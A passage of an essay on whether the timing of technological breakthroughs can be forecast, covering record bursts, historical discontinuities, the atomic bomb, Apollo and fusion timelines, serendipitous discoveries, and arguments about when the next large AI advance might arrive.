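Both figures may show little more than that large advances are rare, though they sound like evidence of sudden progress. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, about 11% of the yearly observations contained an advance. If advances came at random at that rate, 89% of bursts would last only one year, because the following year would usually have no advance. The observed 77.8% is lower, so advances may have bunched together slightly. The 79.3% is high partly because every window starts with a large gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong accept that they would need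 to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events to establish punctuated equilibrium.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast which capabilities would advance in a given year. A simple model used four facts about a capability's history, including how much it had improved recently and how long ago it had last advanced. A fuller model added 20 market indicators, such as how many manufacturers were competing near the frontier and how quickly the number of products was growing. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023.

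The models were compared on how well they ranked the capabilities, using a score called the AUC. If each capability that advanced in a given year is paired with each one that did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the one that advanced. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Adding the 20 extra indicators lowered the score by 0.042 on average, so the fuller model got about four more pairs in every hundred wrong. It did worse in 15 of the 19 years.

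The simple model did not predict well either. In 2009 and 2016, the two years when the extra indicators did the most harm, it scored 0.539 and 0.621. Its probabilities were no better than a constant guess of 11% for every capability every year, although nobody could have known that percentage beforehand. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome (counting an advance as 1 and no advance as 0) was 0.098 for the model and about the same for the constant guess.

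The fuller model probably did worse because it had too little training data. The whole test contained only 262 advances, and some of the earliest training sets had as few as 55 observations. The model also became overconfident. When it predicted a 20% to 30% chance of an advance, one followed only 10.7% of the time.

So people outside the industry could not use these data to predict which capability would jump next. Manufacturers might have been able to predict it, because they usually know what they plan to release the next year. The catalogues don't cover those plans, prices or sales.

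### Why attempts and years give different pictures

M'Hamdi and Jeong also measured the irregularity of the intervals between advances by their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0 for perfectly regular intervals and 1 for a long series of exponential ones. Within capabilities it averaged 0.79. At first sight, advances seem to have come more regularly than they would at a constant rate, the opposite of what Yin and Wang found.

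But most capabilities advanced only a few times, and the average of 0.79 rests on about three intervals for each. A set of three intervals seldom includes a very long one, so it tends to look more regular than it should. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, calculated that *n* events placed at random give a coefficient of about

√((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))

This comes to 0.71 for three intervals, 0.90 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. By that standard, 0.79 is no sign of regularity.

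A better check is to shuffle the dates of the advances within each capability and see how often chance produces a result as extreme as the real one. When M'Hamdi and Jeong shuffled dates across the whole period, chance rarely produced a coefficient as extreme as the real one (*p* = 0.006). They also found that the odds of an advance fell by about 9% with each year since the last one, which suggests clustering, though this result was weaker (*p* = 0.048). They then shuffled only within eight-year blocks, in case some periods were busier than others. Neither result met their threshold for significance in this test, and the second almost disappeared (*p* = 0.716). Any clustering may therefore come from slow changes in the pace of the industry rather than from one advance leading to another.

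The two studies are compatible, because records that take more and more attempts can still arrive at regular intervals when effort grows. For example, if the total number of attempts doubles every year, records at attempts 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 arrive one year apart.

Another difference is that Yin and Wang counted every improvement to the single best solution, while M'Hamdi and Jeong counted only large rises near the top of the range of products on sale. Companies also choose when to launch a product, and may hold back an improvement until it justifies a new model.

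There is therefore good evidence that small improvements come in bursts when the gaps between them are measured in attempts, though most of it comes from contests and benchmarks. Predicting the date of a breakthrough requires evidence about large advances and the number of years between them. That evidence is weak both for and against bursts, because three intervals per capability are too few to show much about spacing.

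### Jumps in long histories

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers much longer periods. It measures, in years, how far an advance jumps ahead of the previous trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that takes it to 800 now produces 100 years of progress in five years, so AI Impacts would call it a 95-year discontinuity.

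The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of which were of at least a hundred. Many of these occurred in histories so patchy that nobody could be sure what the trend had been. Only ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
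- the SS Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles up
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
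- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, in 1987

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained at least one jump of this size. The researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to be discontinuous and asked other people to suggest more, so this share is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. The LessWrong essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate look at 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have big discontinuities. Its author guesses that a third of these, or 4 of the 50, would hold up under closer study, and thinks that even this may be too high.

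A jump in a measure is also different from a breakthrough. The Great Eastern was an enormous steamship but not a new kind of ship. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Korzekwa notes that many jumps in ship size and building height seem to have happened because somebody had the money and the wish to build something huge. Penicillin, by contrast, produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. According to Grace, it was not much more effective against syphilis than the drug it replaced, but it was far less terrible to take. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend, and chess programs improved smoothly for decades.

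A large jump is not always hard to time, either. A missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first one to make the crossing had to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the jump. The second telegraph cable came eight years after the first, and most of the delay was due to lack of support, so predicting its date would have required more knowledge of fundraising than of cables.

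Discontinuities may help to predict the rate of progress that follows them. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discontinuity in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. This pattern resembles Yin and Wang's finding that a recent record makes another more likely. Grace describes the link between discontinuities and changes in rate as a quick observation that still needs checking.

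### Search or design?

This research shows that progress is uneven, but not that selection makes it uneven, because none of it separates progress by trial and selection from progress by design. Most of Yin and Wang's data consist only of scores in the order people achieved them. A Formula 1 lap time, for example, doesn't show whether the team calculated the shape of a new wing or tried out dozens. The distributors' catalogues list only finished components, so they don't show how many failures there were.

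The contest data come a little closer to showing whether people guessed or planned, because Miu and colleagues could see how much each entrant changed. But a programmer can make a small change on a guess or after working out what it will do, and the code looks the same either way. Yin and Wang's model treats every new version of a component as a random draw. A good fit shows only that blind search could have produced the patterns, and the contestants may still have planned their changes.

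Only the wheel-building experiments tested what people understood. Participants adjusted the weights on a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, and each person had five trials and could see some of the previous person's results. Afterwards they looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. One team concluded that the wheels had improved over the generations without anyone understanding why, which would be close to pure selection. Another team repeated the experiment and concluded that people's reasoning about the wheel was important. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran it a third time, with 90 participants, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They obtained similar wheel speeds but argued that the experiment cannot settle whether understanding mattered,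 because it measures what people do, not how they think.

The histories of AI Impacts' cases are known, and they include large jumps that theory indicated were possible as well as ones it seemed to rule out. Physicists understood from theory that a nuclear chain reaction could release vastly more energy than any chemical explosive, although those on the Manhattan Project disagreed widely about how powerful the first bomb would be. Physicists also thought the accepted theory of superconductivity ruled it out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but then found it in a ceramic at more than 90. Grace leaves open whether jumps come more often from new insights than from continuing with known methods, and the ten hand-picked events could not settle that question.

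## What narrows the date: known theory and ready tools

According to premise 3, it is much easier to predict when an advance will arrive if people design it from a known theory than if they find it by trial and error. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing seem to support this, since both projects began with most of the theory known and finished fairly close to their predicted dates. Fusion power fits the premise less well. Physicists worked out the basic reactions in the 1930s, yet the predicted dates for controlled fusion have been slipping since the 1950s.

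### The bomb and the Moon

In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD estimated that the material for a uranium bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It was ready in July 1945, so a job the committee expected to take two and a half years took four. Forecasts improved as the work went on. On 30 December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wrote that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

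By the time Groves wrote, the physicists had little left to discover about that bomb, which fired one piece of uranium into another. They were so sure of the design that they did not test it first. But in 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gives off too many stray neutrons for the same design to work. The laboratory at Los Alamos had to reorganise around a much harder method, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and had it working a year later.

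President Kennedy set the deadline for a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, when only one American had been in space, on a 15-minute flight. An early draft of the speech named 1967, but NASA officials asked for a looser date, and Kennedy promised a landing before the end of the decade. NASA needed the extra time after a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967. No crew flew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.

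### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Most fusion power plant designs must hold an extremely hot gas, called a *plasma*, together long enough for the nuclei to fuse. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Later forecasts have been little more accurate.

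| Forecast | Target | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD committee, 1941 | Material for a uranium bomb | End of 1943 | July 1945 |
| Groves, 1944 | First uranium bomb | About 1 August 1945 | Used on 6 August 1945 |
| Kennedy, 1961 | People on the Moon | By the end of the decade | July 1969 |
| Bhabha, 1955 | A way to control fusion | By 1975 | Missed |
| US Congress, 1980 | Demonstration fusion plant | About 2000 | Never built |
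| ITER, an international project, 2006 | First plasma | 2016 | Start of research now due in 2034 |
| Helion, a private company, 2021 | Net electricity from a prototype | 2024 | Company now has an easier target |

Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion now aims only to show that its prototype can turn some fusion energy into electricity, not that it can produce net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes. The company has also removed from its website a prediction that its first power plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and an executive has said that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that cast doubt on the design. One of them, Timothée Nicolas, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem wrong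 by orders of magnitude, though he counts himself among the pessimists. Helion replies that its machine can recover energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

Other firms also promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. One of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has published papers that it says confirm that its planned plant will produce more electricity than it uses. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that some researchers want to see results from a working reactor first. In TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, and a commercial reactor to arrive only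 around the middle of the century.

In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet of fuel, more than the laser light had delivered to it. But this was less than 1% of the electricity the lasers used, which was about 422 megajoules.

### Why the results differed

Money is part of the explanation. The bomb cost about $2 billion and the Moon programme about $25 billion, both in the money of the time, and NASA took more than 4% of federal spending in its peak year. Private fusion firms have raised almost $10 billion over the past decade, according to Gibney. In 1976 American planners estimated that a demonstration plant could be running by about 1990 with the most generous funding, but never with the least. Government spending later fell far below the plans that had dates, so some of the old forecasts depended on money that never came.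 In June 2026 the US Department of Energy published a road map for commercial fusion on "the most rapid, responsible timeline in history", but the administration's budget asks for roughly $40 million less for fusion (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

It also matters how many problems remain and whether engineers have to solve all of them. The bomb project worked on three ways of enriching uranium at once, and on reactors to make plutonium as well. Suppose that each of three routes has an even chance of working by a certain date, and that any one of them will do. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)³, or about 88%. (The real uranium plants ended up feeding one another, so they were not pure alternatives.)

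A fusion plant needs walls that can survive intense heat and radiation, a way to run for long periods, and in many designs a way to make its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen used as fuel. TechSpot reports that people have made tritium this way only under laboratory conditions. If each of these three problems independently has an even chance of being solved by a given date, the chance of solving all three by then is (1/2)³, or about 13%.

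The generals were also willing to accept a crude bomb. Less than 2% of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb underwent fission, and no power company could afford that much waste. The effect of such loose requirements is even clearer with fusion. American physicists set off a large fusion explosion in November 1952, less than three years after President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue. They did not have to control the reaction or sell the energy. The long delay has been in building a reactor that runs steadily and cheaply enough for a utility to buy.

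Finally, the theory of fusion was less complete than it looked. Physicists could calculate how much energy two nuclei would release, but not how a hot plasma would behave, and plasmas kept losing heat faster than people expected. Fusion was not yet a case of analytical design in 1955, so its delays don't refute premise 3. But Bhabha evidently thought physicists knew enough. A forecaster who relies on premise 3 has to judge whether a theory is complete, and may find out only after the predicted date has passed.

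### The projects people forget

People remember the atomic bomb and the Moon landing because they succeeded, so these two cases can't show how often designed projects finish on schedule. Two months before the Moon speech, Kennedy cancelled a project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. It had run for nearly 15 years and cost about $1 billion, and a useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. Engineers already knew how to build reactors and aircraft, but they could not make an adequately shielded reactor light enough to be worth flying. GlaxoSmithKline's antibiotic screens also started from well-established biology, and they produced no drug.

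Even a design that engineers understand well can be very late. Builders began work on Olkiluoto 3, an ordinary nuclear fission reactor in Finland, in 2005 and expected to finish in 2009. It began regular production in 2023, so it took about 18 years instead of four. Still, that is only about four and a half times the planned duration, in one of the industry's worst cases. When people search for a single rare find at a known rate, the slowest tenth of searches take at least 22 times as long as the fastest tenth. Premise 3 is probably right about the direction of the difference, but nobody can measure its size without a full list of designed projects and their original dates, which doesn't exist.

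### The chain reaction

The bomb looks much less predictable from an earlier starting date. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could make a nucleus release energy and two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus. The number of reactions would double at every step, and after 80 doublings it would reach about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

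Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would behave this way, so his design lacked an essential part. He suspected beryllium, and later indium, and was wrong about both.

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had already begun firing neutrons at uranium that year. They split nuclei without realising it and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, who were not trying to split anything, found barium in their irradiated uranium. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium, so the nucleus must have split. On 21 December, before the news reached him, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty that there was no longer any need to keep his patent. He withdrew the letter a few weeks later.

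In 1937, even the person who had thought hardest about a chain reaction could not have predicted when one would be achieved. Once people knew about fission, the next steps came quickly. Groups in Paris and New York found within weeks of one another in early 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons, and the MAUD committee made its forecast two years later. The design work was fairly easy to time, but it could not begin until someone had discovered fission, which nobody had planned.

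James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, so Szilard could have been sure that nobody could find fission by firing neutrons at uranium before then.

### New tools and unplanned discoveries

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics, argues that the dates of most unplanned discoveries are constrained in this way. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), he examined more than 750 major discoveries, of which about one in six reportedly involved serendipity. Times Higher Education mentions estimates as high as half, but gives no comparable sample. The serendipitous moments tended to come soon after the first use of a powerful new tool. An improved microscope revealed cells, for example, and a discharge tube revealed X-rays. Other researchers with the same tool could have found the same thing, so luck may affect who makes a discovery more than when it happens.

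Krauss also measured the gap between a tool and the discovery it made possible, and reports that it averaged 30 years in the 1800s, 21 years in the first half of the 1900s and 10 years in the second half, and has since fallen to 6. If the hazard rate of a discovery is constant once the tool exists, and the average wait is 10 years, half of the discoveries would come within 7 years of the tool and the middle 80% between 1 and 23 years after it. That range is wide, but before 1932 people knew much less than that about when fission would be discovered.

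The weakness is that Krauss started from discoveries and looked back for the tools. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026) describes the sample as all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes up to 2022, plus others from textbooks and "top 100" lists. The sample therefore leaves out tools that led to nothing important. A forecaster needs to know how often a new tool leads to a major discovery, which depends on how many tools there have been. If scientists introduced 1,000 new tools over the period, a new one would be well worth watching. If they introduced 100,000, fewer than one in a hundred could have led to any of the 750 discoveries, unless some discoveries depended on several tools.

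The gaps may also be short partly because of how a new tool is defined. In *Discovery tools* (2026), which uses the same Nobel discoveries, Krauss counts a discovery as relying on a new tool only if the tool had been developed recently. If the gaps were measured using the same rule, they exclude discoveries made with old instruments, which would have had long gaps.

A more basic objection is that tools are themselves hard to predict. *Discovery tools* gives good evidence for this, although Krauss uses that evidence to argue that governments should set up laboratories for inventing tools. Of the ten tools behind the most Nobel discoveries, six cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. Kary Mullis developed PCR, which copies DNA, with little more than a test tube, some reagents and a source of heat. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929. These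 figures seem to cover materials but not salaries, but projects this small still gave outsiders little to notice. Three of the ten tools came out of doctoral research, and most of the inventors were not well known.

Large instruments are easier to anticipate. Physicists spent decades planning and building LIGO, a pair of detectors for ripples in space called gravitational waves. They detected the first wave in September 2015, just as an upgraded version of LIGO was starting work. They knew from theory how sensitive the detectors needed to be. Astronomers can sometimes expect a surprise without such a theory. Fabian (2009), in *Serendipity in Astronomy*, suggests that finding new things generally requires extending what astronomers can observe by a factor of more than about three. Someone who knows when a telescope that powerful will open can say when surprises will become more likely, but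 not what they will be.

### Discoveries that people make twice

If discoveries become possible at a particular time, several people should make the same one at about that time, and they often do. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population, though Telmo Pievani, in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, puts Wallace 15 years behind. The sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of multiple discovery. Merton reported in 1961 that 179 involved two discoverers, 51 three, and the rest more. He concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries made by one person would have been made by someone else too if the news had not spread first.

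Dean Simonton showed in 1979 that chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery, and that the average number who make it is μ. The probability that exactly *k* people do so follows the *Poisson distribution*:

P(*k*) = μ^*k* e^(−μ) / *k*!

With μ at about 0.8, this comes close to the numbers in Simonton's list of 579 multiple discoveries:

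| Independent discoverers | Simonton's list | Expected if μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 |

The same formula gives a 36% chance that exactly one person makes a discovery and a 45% chance that nobody does. If the model is right, multiple discoveries don't show that discoveries are inevitable, because more than twice as many potential discoveries were missed entirely as were made by two or more people. But the list can't confirm this, since it leaves out discoveries made by one person or by nobody.

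For a forecaster, the gaps in time between discoveries matter more than the counts. If many groups are searching and their combined chance of success per year stays constant, the wait between the first and second discoveries varies about as much as the wait for the first. If people search for fifty years without success and then two groups succeed in the same year, the chance of success has probably just risen, perhaps because a missing tool or fact has become available.

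In Merton's collection, only about 20% of the cases took place within a single year, and in about 34% a decade or more separated the first discovery from the last. Both figures partly depend on how well known the first discovery became. Once a discovery is widely known, others stop looking for it, which prevents many of the longer gaps. Obscure publication makes long gaps more likely. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed, and three botanists reported similar results in 1900. The figures suggest that the time can be ripe for a discovery for ten years or more before anyone makes it, so knowing that the time is ripe usually lets a forecaster narrow the date to a decade, but not to a year.

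### Mature research and new drugs

In medicine, publication counts offer a way to measure ripeness. For each of 138 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, counted the papers published on the drug's target, usually the molecule in the body that it acts on. The running total typically follows an S-shaped curve. They called the point where growth speeds up most the *initiation* of the research, and the point where it slows down most the *established* point.

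The curve fitted the research behind 102 of the drugs. The median year of initiation was 1974. The research took a median of 25 years from initiation to reach the established point, and regulators approved the drugs a median of 36 years after initiation. They approved none of the 102 before the research reached the established point. For cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* gives an average of 41 years from initiation to approval and nine years from the established point to approval.

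This rule suggests that investors should not expect a drug while research on its target is still growing fast. However, McNamee and colleagues studied only approved drugs, and they warn that they don't know how many failures were due to immature research. The established point is also hard to recognise at the time. A forecaster in 1999 would have needed several more years of papers to tell a lasting slowdown from a pause.

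They also found that clinical development took an average of 11.5 years for the 29 drugs whose trials began before the established point, compared with 8.5 years for the other 73. Part of this gap may be a statistical artifact. Regulators approved no drug before that point, so all 29 early projects had to span it, and long projects are more likely than short ones to span any given date.

McNamee and colleagues expected maturity to matter for drugs that chemists had found through their targets, but not for those found by screening on cells or animals, which doesn't require understanding the target. Yet the proportions of drugs whose trials began after the established point were similar, at 10 of the 15 screened drugs on the curve and 63 of the other 87. Fifteen drugs are too few to settle the matter, but the curve may partly reflect something else, such as how much money was being spent on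 a disease.

### Right about the technology, wrong about the year

Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that this kind of foresight is of little use to the people who have it. The essay discusses Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers expected something much like today's networked life. Branwen finds that they were remarkably accurate about what would happen but often wrong about when, by a few years or a decade. The company General Magic had a similar vision of small touchscreen devices in 1989, but it was Apple and Google that succeeded with it, nearly twenty years later.

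Virtual reality took even longer. People foresaw it in the 1950s, but a good headset needed cheap screens, sensors and batteries, which came from decades of progress in electronics and from making billions of smartphones. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that somebody could have built its first headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in 2008 for about $500, but nobody was paying attention. Luckey launched it in 2012. Component prices therefore set the earliest possible date, and inattention delayed the headset by a few more years.

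Branwen thinks asking experts won't help much, because researchers have little reason to say that their field should wait twenty years. They may also misjudge what their field lacks. In a 1969 poll, AI researchers broadly agreed that hardware was not their main obstacle. Branwen estimates that they had at most a millionth of the computing power they needed.

These examples count against premise 3, because smartphones and headsets needed no new scientific principle and people still got the dates wrong. But Branwen writes mostly about startups, which can go bankrupt if they are three years early. A government planning for the next twenty years can tolerate that error. Branwen also accepts that a steady trend such as Moore's law can help an agency like DARPA, which funds research for the US military, judge timing to within a decade or so.

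### What to watch for

Forecasters can check whether anyone has shown that each essential part of a designed project works, whether there is an alternative for each part that hasn't worked yet, and how crude a result the customer would accept. They can also check whether the remaining time is shrinking. In July 1941 the bomb's uranium was expected to take two and a half years, and in December 1944 the bomb was seven months away. In both 2006 and 2024, ITER was expected to start ten years later. A change in the target, such as Helion's switch from net electricity to any electricity, is also a warning sign, because the project can then meet its date without doing what people originally expected.

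An unplanned discovery has no schedule, but forecasters can look for signs that its hazard rate has recently risen. The rate may have risen if a new instrument has come into wide use, a necessary component has become cheap, or separate groups have begun to report the same results. These signs would not have let forecasters predict the year fission was discovered, but Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932 would have been a good reason to start watching.

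## Forecasting the next large advance in AI

Nobody knows whether companies can turn large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, into *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think AGI will take a new idea, perhaps one as important as the transformer or deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). If they are right, the date of AGI depends on when somebody finds that idea.

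### A forecast from Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates when the next large advance in AI might come. He dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, and applies Lindy's law to the time since each. Nine years without another advance as large as the transformer gives a median wait of nine more years and a one-in-four chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median wait is 16 more years, with a one-in-four chance of one within about five.

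The arithmetic is correct, but Alexander leaves out the later dates. The table shows how many years after 2026 the chance of success reaches each level.

| Size of the next advance | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 3 in 4 | 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| As large as deep learning | 1.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 | 144 |

Alexander needs only the early dates because he wants to show that people who expect a new paradigm can't assume AGI is far off. But an advance as large as the transformer is just as likely to take more than 27 years as to come within three years.

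The law's only input is the date of the last advance, which people can reasonably dispute. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason step by step before answering (2024). If the 2024 advance is large enough to count, the median wait falls to two years. Landmarks also take time to recognise. In 2018 few people would have ranked the transformer alongside deep learning, because its inventors had tested it mainly on translation. Someone may already have published the next large idea, in which case nine years is the wrong starting point.

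Nine years is also only the latest gap. Alexander lists three advances since the first neural networks of the 1950s that were at least as large as the transformer, including the transformer itself, or about one every 23 years. At that constant rate, the median wait would be 16 years, and the chance of another such advance within three years would be 12% instead of 25%. But three advances are too few to estimate a rate well, and the gaps between them were 43 and 7 years.

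A constant rate also doesn't account for the field's growth. Alexander answers the worry that researchers find the easy ideas first by arguing that fields usually add enough people to keep the pace roughly steady. AI has added people unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to contribute too, so he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. If the law held for total research effort rather than years, and that effort doubled every three years, the chance of success would reach 90% after 10 years instead of 81 years.

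This works only if the growing effort goes into looking for a new paradigm, and it may not. Alexander argues that companies have little reason to risk money on a replacement while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects them to try the proposals they already have and find a working one within months. Antibiotics are a discouraging precedent, because drug companies had plenty of compounds and targets to try and still went decades without much success. AI companies can test ideas far more quickly, but all of their proposals could still fail.

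A new idea might also need years of development. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander thinks most of that time went into building larger models, which companies can now do straight away. But diffusion models also took five years, partly because researchers had to find a better way to train them.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's law as a default for people who don't understand the process they are forecasting. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect another eruption fairly soon. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the visitor shouldn't wait for one. But he says a good model of the process is better than the law. Forecasters know much more about AI than the visitor knows about the geyser, so they mostly disagree about which facts belong in the model.

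### Missing ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind requires many ideas about how to learn and think. In his view, evolution found these ideas through a very rich search, and people have found only a few. He also thinks the performance of current AI systems is weak evidence that people are close to finding the rest, because the systems did poorly on truly new problems and needed far more data than people do.

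The researcher Carl Shulman argues that the chance of reaching AGI in any one year should be unusually high, because the industry is increasing its computing power much faster than it did for most of AI's history. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if every necessary input is growing. He thinks the scarce input is original thought about what intelligence is, since most new researchers scale up or vary existing ideas, and many work on the same ones. Some insights also have to come after others, so extra people can't work on them at the same time.

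The number of missing ideas matters a lot for near-term forecasts. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait with *Erlang distributions*, which describe the total length of several exponential waits in a row, and allowing for uncertainty about how many there are. Suppose the total wait averages 20 years. If one idea is missing, the chance of finding it within three years is 14%. If three equally difficult ideas are missing and must be found in order, the chance of finding them all in that time is about 1%. So someone who thinks several ideas are missing can reject Alexander's one-in-four chance without expecting a longer wait on average.

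Some people reply that evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything, so a large enough computer could do the same. Benson-Tilsen agrees that evolution shows a search can succeed, but he doesn't think it shows that one will succeed soon. Somebody would have to build a simulated world in which intelligence could evolve, and he expects most attempts to produce almost nothing. Simplifying the world to save computing power might remove whatever made evolution work. Evolution also needed a long sequence of generations, and engineers can't shorten that sequence just by running more simulations in parallel.

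Demski's main evidence on the other side is that AI companies have changed methods twice in recent years, each time raising the limit on what their models could learn:

1. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written about in large quantities.
2. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers, as ChatGPT was in 2022, can at best produce whatever people can recognise as good.
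3. A model trained on problems that a computer can grade, as reasoning models have been since 2024, can go beyond human examples and human judgement on those problems. Some of the improvement also carries over to other tasks.

Demski also disputes that the need for huge amounts of data is a fundamental limit. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers try to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. With some changes to the design and more passes through the data, they have trained models that match GPT-2, released in 2019.

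One worry is that each solved problem will only reveal another. Demski replies that researchers trying to make AI more capable can keep trying after any number of failures. Being able to retry makes eventual success more likely, but it does not narrow the date much. The chemists looking for one compound in 10,000 could also try again after every failure, and one laboratory in ten was still looking after 46 years.

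Demski's best reply is that AI may find some of the missing ideas itself. It would only need to become good enough at research to take over the search, even if it remained worse than people at many other things. Benson-Tilsen's estimate of how quickly people have original ideas would then matter much less.

Others point out that researchers have only recently been able to train models using roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. If some good ideas work only at that scale, the earlier failure to find them is weak evidence that they are rare. Similarly, physicists could not have discovered fission by firing neutrons at uranium before they had a source of neutrons.

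### Evolution's jumps

It took humans only a few million years to become vastly more capable than the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, and some people expect AI to make a similar jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the comparison is misleading because evolution selected for having descendants, not for the ability to build a civilisation. Being slightly better at learning from others may not have helped an individual much in having descendants. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so they will probably adopt each simple improvement soon after it becomes possible, which would make progress smoother.

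Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questions both parts of this argument. Culture may have become valuable suddenly, whatever evolution was selecting for. If each person copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about 20. Ngo gave a 40% chance that a sudden gain of this kind was the main reason other animals lack advanced culture, a 45% chance to explanations closer to Christiano's, and a 15% chance to the possibility that culture depends on other complex skills.

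Ngo also thinks people overlook simple ideas for long periods, as AI researchers did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. A critic replied that people don't have to be especially good at selecting, because they are at least selecting for intelligence, which evolution was not.

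The history of AI supports both sides. Neural networks were out of favour for years, which fits Ngo's view, but OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer within about a year of the design's publication. AI now has far more researchers and money than in the 1970s, so a simple and obviously useful idea would probably be adopted fairly soon. Researchers could still overlook an idea for years if its value is hard to see in small tests.

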